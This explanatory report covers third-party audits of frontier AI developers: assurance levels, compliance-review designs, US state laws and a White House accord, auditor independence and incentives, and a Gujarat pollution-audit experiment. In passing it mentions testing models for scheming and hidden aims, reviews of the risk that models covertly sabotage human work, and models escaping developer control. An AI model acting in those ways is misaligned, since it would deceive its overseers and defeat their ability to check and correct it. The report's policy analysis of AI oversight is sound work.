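# How independence and public-interest representation affect the findings of third-party audits of AI developers

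## What a third-party audit of an AI developer is

In a third-party audit, an organisation that is neither the AI developer nor one of its customers examines the developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. This report covers developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. All three have published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. The paper starts from the problem that hardly anyone outside the teams that apply a framework can tell whether the company follows it. Customers and governments cannot, and the company's own board may not be able to either.

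Auditing is an old solution to this sort of problem. Shareholders cannot go through a company's books, so accountants do it for them. Auditing AI developers is a newer practice. Most outside work so far has consisted of tests on single models under private contracts, although some laws will soon require developers to be audited.

### The parties and the steps

Whoever commissions an audit chooses the auditor, agrees the terms and usually pays. In AI, this is mostly the developer being audited. Business customers, investors, insurers, regulators, and the developer's board and staff rely on the report. Members of the public who never bought the product but live with its effects also have a stake in the report, though they normally have no part in producing it.

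An audit by a company's own experts is called a first-party audit, according to Wright's (2022) summary of interviews with people who work in the field. Such audits can be useful, but they fall outside the definition above.

Audits follow much the same steps whatever their subject. Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and to hold back any model that scores above a threshold. That promise supplies the audit's criteria, though a law or an industry standard could also supply them. The next step is to set the scope, which covers which models and months to audit and whether to include models that only the developer's own staff use. The auditor then gathers evidence by reading test records, interviewing staff or running its own tests, and judges whether the evidence meets the criteria. This judgment is rarely mechanical because, for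 example, a model may have scored just under the threshold on a test that the developer ran carelessly. The auditor reports its findings, perhaps in full to the board and in summary to the public, and the developer may or may not act on them. A clean finding means the auditor concluded that nothing within the scope obliges the developer to change anything.

Real audits return to earlier steps more often than this list suggests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed proposal for the field, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect auditors to work closely with developers, who may fix problems before anything is published. So a favourable report can begin as an unfavourable one, and outsiders who read only the published version may never learn about the original problems.

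### Four kinds of examination

People use the word "audit" loosely, for work that differs a good deal in what it can establish.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) runs sets of tasks that measure how well a model can carry out AI research on its own. Apollo Research tests for scheming, where a model pursues aims that it hides from the people using it. Both examples come from *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body. The guide sorts outside assessments by purpose. An outsider may confirm the developer's own results, for instance by re-running the tests, or may test the same safety claim with different methods. An outsider may also lend expertise that the developer lacks, as when a biologist helps design a test for internal use. Lending expertise does not check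 a claim, so it should not be counted as an audit. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published model documentation sometimes mentions outside evaluators without naming them or describing their methods. Readers therefore cannot always tell whether an outsider checked a claim or only lent expertise.

In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company does what it promised in its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues report that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have committed to commissioning such reviews. These reviews do not assess whether the promises are good enough, which Homewood and colleagues call adequacy, so a company with a weak framework could be found fully compliant.

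To certify a company's security, an auditor checks how the company protects its information. Anthropic, for example, holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. The certificate is not evidence of how Anthropic's models respond to dangerous requests. Technology companies tend to advertise their certificates but keep the audit reports confidential.

An organisation-wide audit examines a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together. No AI developer has yet had a full audit of this kind. The closest equivalent is in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires certain online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits of their compliance with the law.

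Auditing the whole organisation matters because a correct verdict on one part can mislead people about the rest, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Specialists could each audit one part, and Apollo Research once divided the field this way, into audits of AI systems, security, deployment, training design and governance. But an auditor might clear the flagship chatbot while a preview version for a business partner runs with weaker safeguards. Or the public product might be well defended while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, sit on a poorly protected server. The auditor's praise for the public product would still be accurate, but a thief who copied the weights could run the model with no safeguards.

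### Frontier AI auditing and its assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information to do both. "Frontier" includes general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The proposal covers four groups of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

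Audits can vary widely in depth, so the proposal includes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that express how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. The levels don't grade the developer, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The cost figures are rough estimates, and the dates for the upper two levels assume heavy investment.

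| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents about that system | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of training logs; full safety documentation; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
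| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full view of all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The auditor has to take less on trust at each higher level. At AAL-1, it accepts the company's statements largely at face value. It can catch dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps in the paperwork. A typical conclusion would be modest, such as that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and compares written procedure with actual practice. That should expose sloppiness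 and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it.

AAL-3 is the first level at which an audit is expected to detect deception. The auditor follows major training runs and releases as they happen and can interview anyone relevant, so only very sophisticated concealment, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment, should go undetected. Someone other than the developer must pay the auditor. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. Several separate teams inspect the company, and their conclusions are supposed to hold even against a well-funded and determined effort to deceive them.

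Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their sense did not yet exist. They nevertheless counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, a document on the danger of the company's models covertly undermining human work, among the first audits at AAL-1. These statements seem inconsistent partly because AAL-1 requires very little, and they acknowledge that such engagements would not qualify as audits under some other industries' standards. Most evaluators at that time had only an ordinary user's access. Their account also predates the embedded assessments of 2026, in which outside staff work inside the developer. For the near future, they recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

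Whoever defines an audit helps determine who may sell one, so the affiliations of the people who drew up this scale matter, though they don't make it wrong. Three of them work at METR, whose own review appears on the scale, and others come from Apollo Research and from insurance and product-testing businesses that could gain from a market in audits. Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, runs a nonprofit institute called AVERI. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), partly from an AI insurance business and from current and former employees of the developers. Brundage described it as a think tank that is not trying to win corporate customers.

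### Ways of conducting a compliance review

A compliance review is a smaller undertaking that a developer could order now. Homewood, Brundage and colleagues break it down into six choices: who conducts the review, what the reviewer may look at, how to make the framework checkable, what to disclose, what to do about failures, and when to repeat the review.

There is no obvious choice of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of conducting reviews and keeping secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know frontier AI well but have less experience of reviews and confidentiality. Law firms can sometimes protect sensitive findings under attorney-client privilege. Homewood and colleagues list this as an advantage, but it doesn't help outsiders who want to read the findings. Homewood and colleagues favour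 combinations, usually a Big Four firm with specialists working under it.

Auditors can draw evidence from four layers of the company. Organisation charts and board minutes show how it intends to govern itself, and internal reports and process documents show how it has turned those intentions into procedures. Interviews and observation show what staff actually do. Test results, system logs and the models themselves allow a technical check. Each further layer allows firmer findings but puts more of the company's secrets at risk.

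Many of the framework's commitments are vague, which makes compliance hard to check. A reviewer can grade the commitments as written, or the company can break each one into controls, which are small measures that a reviewer can check one by one. For a commitment to keep the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) accurate after release, the controls might be that two named employees monitor it and that the company reviews its threat model every quarter. A third method is to rate each process by its maturity, from improvised to fully managed, but Homewood and colleagues think that goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

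They group the options into three packages. In the minimalist package, a Big Four firm reads the high-level documents and grades the framework as written. The company then publicly acknowledges that a review took place, but it need not disclose the result, delay any release or repeat the review. The middle package adds an evaluation organisation, evidence from internal procedures and staff interviews, and a short set of controls. The review happens every year, and the company publishes the overall result and holds back certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. In the comprehensive package, the reviewers use all four layers of evidence and a full set of controls. The company publishes a summary report and gives more detail to government bodies and major customers.

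A company could truthfully claim to have had an independent review after any of these, but the claim would mean very little after the minimalist one. Homewood and colleagues warn that high-level documents may not reveal gaps in compliance. Their comprehensive package also omits the strictest options they discuss, which are a detailed public report and a delay until the company fully complies. They allow that a company that promises a delay might first select the findings it agrees with, so even an entirely honest reviewer can fail to change anything.

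### Independence and representation

An auditor is independent if it is free from ties or pressures that could bias its choice of questions, its judgement or its reporting. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, as does one that fears losing access to the developer's next model.

Public-interest representation would give people who could be harmed by AI, or bodies that speak for them or for the public, a formal part in the audit or its oversight. This could change which risks the auditor looks for. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes cyberattacks and emotional dependence in its list of risks, but its design leaves out the gradual loss of human skills and economic upheaval. There may be good reasons for those exclusions, but the people who stand to lose their skills or jobs might have chosen differently.

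Several writers on auditing treat independence and public-interest representation separately. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) has one requirement for including people who experience the consequences of a system's failures, and another for the auditor's role, independence and access. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society organisation, has asked the European Commission for auditor funding that does not depend on the audited platforms and, separately, for auditors to consider evidence from researchers who have not been officially vetted. Brundage and colleagues include independence, but not representation, among their eight design principles. In their scheme, the public is involved mainly through governments, which they expect to provide democratic accountability.

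An auditor can be independent without representing the public. For example, an evaluator might take no money from developers, publish everything it finds and test a model only for biological weapons risks. If employers use the same model to screen job applications and it marks down older candidates, the evaluator will miss this because it doesn't test for it and applicants had no say in what it tests. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms together with vulnerable communities, complains that most proposals for external audits include only auditors and developers.

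In the reverse case, a developer invites users or residents to comment on its system, but picks the participants, sets the agenda and decides what to do with the answers. People can comment, but no one independent of the developer considers what they say. The selection of participants can also be uneven, at least in development work. In the survey behind *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 58% of respondents had involved typical end-users of their systems and 4% had involved the general public, although 28% acknowledged that their system affected the general public. Companies have commercial reasons to hear from users, who are also customers.

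Auditor independence and public-interest representation both matter when an audit's scope is chosen. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a study of search results, argues that platforms have an incentive to pick auditors by the benchmarks they use. In such a market, an auditor can specialise in questions likely to produce answers that suit the audited company, without falsifying anything. A community group with real power over the scope could insist on a question the company would rather avoid, but it would still need an auditor who was free to publish the answer.

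## What laws, standards and pledges require of the auditor

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. California has passed rules for AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. New York's legislature considered mandatory audits but dropped them. In September 2026, six technology companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors, but no regulator can enforce the pledge. The Illinois law, the California laws and the White House pledge all call for independent auditors but let the company choose the auditor.

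### Where each instrument stands

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, requires a company to hire an auditor every year if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million in revenue the year before. This duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first meets both conditions if that is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Act as the third state law of its type, after California's and New York's, and the first of the three to require an annual audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that it passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. The governor signed it in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*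 (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audit duty begins.

Two California laws of 9 September 2026 deal with auditors. The first, SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to determine by 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization" (IVO), a kind of state-recognised AI auditor. The scheme is voluntary for developers. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, says California acted because the federal government was unable or unwilling to.

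The second law, whose successive versions appear in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. An earlier version covered only audits that a state statute requires, so it would have excluded audits under California's frontier AI law, which requires safety frameworks but not audits.

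New York came closer to mandating outside audits. The first version of its RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) would have required large developers to retain outside auditors and report to the attorney general every year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The audit requirement was dropped during negotiations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and signed amendments, which did not restore the requirement, in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) reports that the amendments narrowed the Act to fewer developers, reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement to 1 January 2027.

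In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides for outside testing of models, which is narrower than an audit of the company. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs agrees to have any model in the Act's highest-risk class tested by independent external evaluators, whom it chooses, as well as by its own staff. It can skip the external evaluators if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has searched and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

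A group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum has also written its own voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. No American law mentions AEF-1, but California could still use it, because SB 813 directs the agency to consider standards that AI auditors have published.

The newest instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.) IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company commits to technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all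 three. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit? | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | Nobody | Nobody, but auditors must register | The six companies, by their own promise |
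| From when? | 1 January 2028 | State criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Signed 29 September 2026; no reported deadline |
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, from the register | The company |
| Which ties are off limits? | A financial interest of either party in the other; payment that depends on the result | Payment that depends on the result; operational or management dependence | Any tie likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; job talks during the audit | None reported |
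| What may the auditor see? | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | No rule | No rule, but the report must list gaps in access | No reported rule |
| What does the public get? | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | No audit findings | Details about the auditor; the report itself goes to the developer | No reported duty to publish |
| What follows an adverse finding? | No order to fix it; possible penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No set consequence | Suggested remedies where appropriate; no duty to adopt them | A board committee is to see that the company fixes it |

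### What the auditor judges the developer against

An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, release a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and avoid materially false statements about any of this. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous and the protection of unreleased model weights.

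The developer, not the Illinois General Assembly, sets the thresholds, so the audit is mostly a compliance review that a developer with lax thresholds can pass. Under the Act, the developer can also relax a threshold it is about to breach, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. An alert auditor may well comment on the timing.

The scope is also narrow because the framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A hiring model that marks down older applicants would fall outside this definition however many people it affected, as would the emotional dependence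 that Brundage and colleagues list as a risk. The required audit also doesn't directly test whether the developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours and protects whistleblowers, because those duties appear in other sections of the Act.

One clause does go beyond checking promises, by requiring the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them real power to do it. An auditor who takes this seriously could report that the person in charge of safety lacks real authority, even if the company had kept every written promise.

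The Accord instead has the outside auditor assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In principle this is tougher than a compliance check, because a monitoring system that staff run exactly by the manual would still fail if it never caught anything. But the company decides what its controls are intended to do. The Accord doesn't set a common testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to agree standards and best practices among themselves. The companies may therefore set many of the criteria for their own audits.

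California's SB 813 also gives industry a role in writing the rules, though not sole control. Its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults a longer list of parties "as appropriate", including consumer, labour and civil-society groups.

### Which ties the texts forbid

Illinois bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the auditor's fee, or its size, depend on the result. Otherwise the developer may pay the auditor directly. The legislature did not route auditors' pay through the Illinois emergency management agency, although the same Act makes large developers pay fees to that agency to share the state's cost of administering the law.

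The Act doesn't define "financial interest", and much could depend on the phrase. Suppose a developer invites three firms to bid for its audit. Two want to interview safety staff without a manager in the room, while the third proposes to work mainly from documents. The developer hires the third firm for a year at a flat fee of $2 million, payable whatever the report concludes. Neither company owns shares in the other, but the fee makes up half of the firm's income.

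On a plain reading, this firm is independent under Illinois law. Its fee is fixed, so it gains nothing this year by being lenient. But it could lose half its income next year if it annoys the client, and it won the work by asking for less. A court might decide that this dependence amounts to a financial interest, but it would have to reconcile that with the Act's express permission for the developer to pay the auditor. Readers of the audit report may not learn about the dependence. The report must disclose the conflicts of interest of the people who worked on the audit and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts, but the Act doesn't clearly require the firm to disclose what share of its income comes from the client.

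California's AB 1405 has a broader rule, which excludes an auditor with any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A critic of the firm in the example could argue that relying on the developer for half its income is such a relationship. The firm would reply that, under the law, "reasonable compensation" for the audit is not by itself a forbidden interest. The critic would then have to show a problem beyond the fee itself, such as its share of the firm's income or a hint about renewal. The critic would have a stronger case than in Illinois, though the developer would still have chosen the auditor.

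SB 813's criteria for an IVO rule out operational or management dependence on the company it assesses, but not financial dependence. They require only that the IVO manage its financial relationships so that they do not affect its judgement. The IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company, provided that payment does not depend on the result. The agency has until 2028 to turn these criteria into working rules, which could be stricter.

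AB 1405 also restricts job moves between auditors and developers. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature weakened this rule during drafting. Under the final text, as CalMatters reproduces it, an individual auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit, but may apply the day after it ends. The rule for people moving from a developer to an audit firm is stricter. The firm can't assign them to examine work for which they had material responsibility at the developer in the previous 12 months. An audit firm also can't audit anything it designed or operated for the developer, which should stop a consultancy from building a company's safety process and then certifying it.

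Licensed accountants and accounting firms count as meeting the independence requirements if they comply with their own profession's standards. This provision covers the Big Four, which Homewood and colleagues expected to lead many compliance reviews.

Enforcement also differs between the states. California can remove an auditor from its register for breaking the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem. Members of the public can report misconduct, and complaints about accountants go to their licensing board. Illinois has no equivalent, and its Act sets no penalty for auditors. If an auditor there was never independent, the attorney general could argue that the developer failed to get the required independent audit.

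### Access and publication

Illinois gives the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. This is much more than the ordinary user's access that most evaluators had in 2025. The developer may attach conditions to protect its secrets, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting copying and note-taking. Some such rules are sensible for material that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding months later.

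Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what sort of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. The attorney general and the emergency management agency can request access to the report, but the Act grants it subject to the same redactions. The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently thought the state might obtain some. The same exemption covers any auditor's working papers that reach the state. Because of these redactions and exemptions, outsiders will have little evidence with which to check a clean finding.

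AB 1405 sends the audit report to the audited company and makes no provision for publishing it. Its rules on the report's contents are better than Illinois's in one respect, because the auditor must state what it did not assess within the agreed scope and where it lacked evidence or access. An Illinois auditor must describe its methods and the type of information it reviewed, but need not say what it could not see. Illinois readers will therefore get a report that may not disclose its gaps, while people outside the company may never see the California report.

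SB 813 also requires a yearly report, but the IVO writes this one about itself and sends it to the agency and the legislature. The report covers the IVO's methods and any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence.

### After an adverse finding

If an Illinois auditor finds that a developer released a model without running a test its framework promised, the auditor describes the deviation, explains the reasons for it and recommends improvements if it has any. The developer then publishes the redacted report. The Act does not require the developer to carry out the recommendations or withdraw the model.

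A developer that breaks its own framework still violates the Act. The attorney general can sue over the violation, but private citizens cannot. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an audit at their second assurance level at $1 million or more, so a first fine might be no larger than the cost of the audit. Few large companies would skip the audit to save money, given the publicity and the higher penalty for a repeat violation. The law therefore seems to rely more on embarrassment than on fines, so it matters who redacts the report.

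Under the Accord, an independent committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports and must make sure the company fixes the problems. On paper, this is the clearest duty to act in any of the American texts. But the company owes this duty to itself, and the reported text does not require the findings to be published, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether the committee had acted.

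Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit. The clause does not mention the audit's result, so lawyers will probably have to argue about how much a bad report, or a good report from a very shallow audit, should count.

Federal law could eventually displace some of these requirements. A developer may satisfy the Illinois Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Act. The Accord is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary and its reported terms include no rules for reporting incidents, but its signatories wrote that codifying the commitments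 may make sense over time. If Congress did so with weaker independence rules, Illinois could cite the equivalence requirement to refuse the substitute, unless Congress also overrode state law.

### The argument over mandatory audits

The main argument for mandatory audits is that published promises are of limited use if nobody checks them. Before the Illinois governor signed the state's bill, the law firm Akerman observed that California and New York both require developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow them. California's AI policy working group had also recommended third-party audits, arguing that they help align companies' commercial incentives with public welfare. Another argument for a mandate is that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to join a voluntary scheme.

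Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. At a hearing on AB 1405, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition told California legislators that business would not work without audited financial statements, according to Citizen Portal, which publishes summaries of public meetings. The comparison is weakest on standards, and Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing has no objective standards and no professional framework for judging whether an auditor is competent. She argued that a register of auditors without standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust.

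Bennett had a point, and the final law partly addresses it. The legislature moved the start of registration from 2027 to 2029 and told auditors to follow industry standards where suitable ones exist. California's criteria for IVOs should be ready a year before registration becomes compulsory. Illinois has less time, because its law requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards" from 1 January 2028, the day California's criteria are due. The first Illinois auditors will have to borrow from accounting and from documents like AEF-1. But auditors may never develop good standards without audits to practise on, and a mandate would at least provide them.

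The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 includes an objection that public bodies might have to coordinate their responsibilities, which would add to the cost. For developers, cost is a much weaker objection in Illinois, where a revenue threshold exempts smaller companies. A $1 million audit is a small expense for a company with revenue of $500 million. Duplication is a more reasonable concern if every state writes its own rules, though SB 813 directs the agency to accept, as far as practicable, reports that a company has prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

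The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to address because neither accounting firms nor evaluation organisations have all the necessary skills. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could meet this requirement by having brought in a few specialists, and the Act doesn't require that they lead the work. The EU Code addresses the shortage more explicitly by excusing a signatory that has looked for an evaluator and failed to find one. This avoids bad audits but can mean that no audit happens, and a developer that would prefer not to be tested has little reason to search hard.

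Critics also expect box-ticking, in which auditors confirm that documents exist but never ask whether the precautions work. The Illinois law encourages this because the auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", the developer writes most of the criteria, and an audit firm that asks awkward questions can lose the contract. Supporters can point to the law's requirements for a detailed assessment of internal controls, a named lead auditor who signs the results, and publication of at least part of the report. These requirements should make a superficial audit easier to spot. Repeating a sample of the audits and comparing the results would help further, but neither Illinois nor California requires this.

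## Who appoints and pays the auditor

Developers that commission an audit nearly always choose the auditor and pay the bill, and even the Illinois law leaves that arrangement in place. The auditor can lose money by reporting bad news, or by hiding it if anyone finds out. Leniency is profitable when the expected loss from reporting is larger than the expected loss from hiding.

### When leniency pays

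Suppose an auditor finds a fault that the developer would rather keep quiet. Let *p* be the chance that an honest report loses the auditor future work that a softer report would have kept, and let *L* be the profit from that work. Let *q* be the chance that someone later exposes the softer report, and *C* the resulting cost to the auditor in fines, lawsuits and lost clients. The auditor gains by softening the finding when

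*p* × *L* > *q* × *C*

In a hypothetical example, an honest report gives the auditor a 50% chance of losing $2 million of work, an expected cost of $1 million. A softened report gives it a 5% chance of losing $10 million, an expected cost of $500,000. Softening the finding leaves the auditor $500,000 better off on average, even though the worst possible loss is five times as large.

An auditor can soften a finding without lying outright, for example by replacing "the developer released two models without the tests it had promised" with "testing was largely consistent with the framework". The vaguer the commitments in a safety framework, the harder it is to prove the second statement false, which lowers *q* and makes leniency safer for the auditor.

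The table applies three possible reforms to the same invented example. Under random assignment, a lottery matches auditors to developers. With pooled fees, developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. Back-checks are separate inspections that test whether the first report was true, and in the table they raise the chance of exposure to an assumed 20%.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest report | Expected cost of a softened report | Which pays better? |
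|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $1 million | $500,000 | Softening, by $500,000 |
| Pooled fees, but developer still chooses | $1 million | $500,000 | Softening, by $500,000 |
| Random assignment | $0 | $500,000 | Honesty, by $500,000 |
| Developer chooses and pays, with back-checks | $1 million | $2 million | Honesty, by $1 million |
| All three reforms | $0 | $2 million | Honesty, by $2 million |

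Pooling audit fees in a shared fund would help a little. A developer could no longer delay payment, haggle over the price or offer a bonus, and the fund could set a fee high enough to cover a proper audit. But the power to choose the auditor matters more than how the auditor is paid, because a developer with that power can still give next year's work to someone else.

Random assignment removes the auditor's risk of losing future work, as long as the developer can't veto the auditor and has no other business to offer it. Back-checks don't remove that risk, but they make dishonesty riskier. In the example, honesty is more profitable for the auditor once the chance of exposure passes 10%. If exposure cost only $900,000, softening the findings would be more profitable even if the auditor were certain to be caught.

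The inequality describes the financial pressure on an auditor, but many auditors would report the fault anyway, out of professional pride or because they care about safety.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on these reforms comes from a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the western Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996 the state's High Court had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and sent the results to the state regulator.

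The old system had more safeguards than most of the American AI laws. The regulator certified each audit team and had to recertify it every two years, according to an earlier draft of the paper (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012). A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But the regulator's reviews of auditors were mostly a formality. In interviews before the experiment, both auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, when a thorough audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business to concentrate on consulting.

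The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The other 233 moved to a new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
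- A common pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the old system.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges took 20% of the pollution readings again. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system to compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks found that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they missed about 88% of violations, and more than half of the plants they reported as within the limit were breaking it.

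Carelessness alone would not explain the errors, because it would have scattered readings on both sides of the particulate limit. Auditors placed nearly three-quarters of the plants in a narrow range just below the limit, while back-checks showed only 19% there. According to the 2012 draft, auditors also falsified most often for the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty, where an honest reading would have displeased the client most.

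Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit reports under the old system falsely showed a plant as compliant. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Reported readings still bunched slightly below the limits, a sign that some leniency remained.

Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more accurately at the plants on the new one, so having better auditors at those plants can't explain the improvement. A firm's honesty with one client is also weak evidence of its honesty with another client under different terms.

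The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had good reason to worry, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them and had cut off the water or electricity of almost 10% of plants in the year before the study. An honest AI audit might have less effect in Illinois, where the penalties are much milder.

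### What Gujarat can and cannot settle

Each plant got either the whole package of reforms or none of it, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who pays. Most of the improvement might have come from assigning auditors at random, or from the back-checks. The fee also nearly doubled, which could have improved the reports even if nobody had been lying for money, because an auditor paid 24,000 rupees for a job that costs 40,000 will probably skip some of the tests. Comparing the same auditors under both systems doesn't rule this out, since they earned more per audit at the reformed plants.

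In the 2012 draft, Duflo and colleagues try to isolate the effect of tying auditors' pay to accuracy, one part of the package. Auditors learned of this change at the start of the second year, and the researchers conclude from the timing that it had a separate effect. But the accuracy bonus was not randomised, and auditors had already had a year to get used to the back-checks. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

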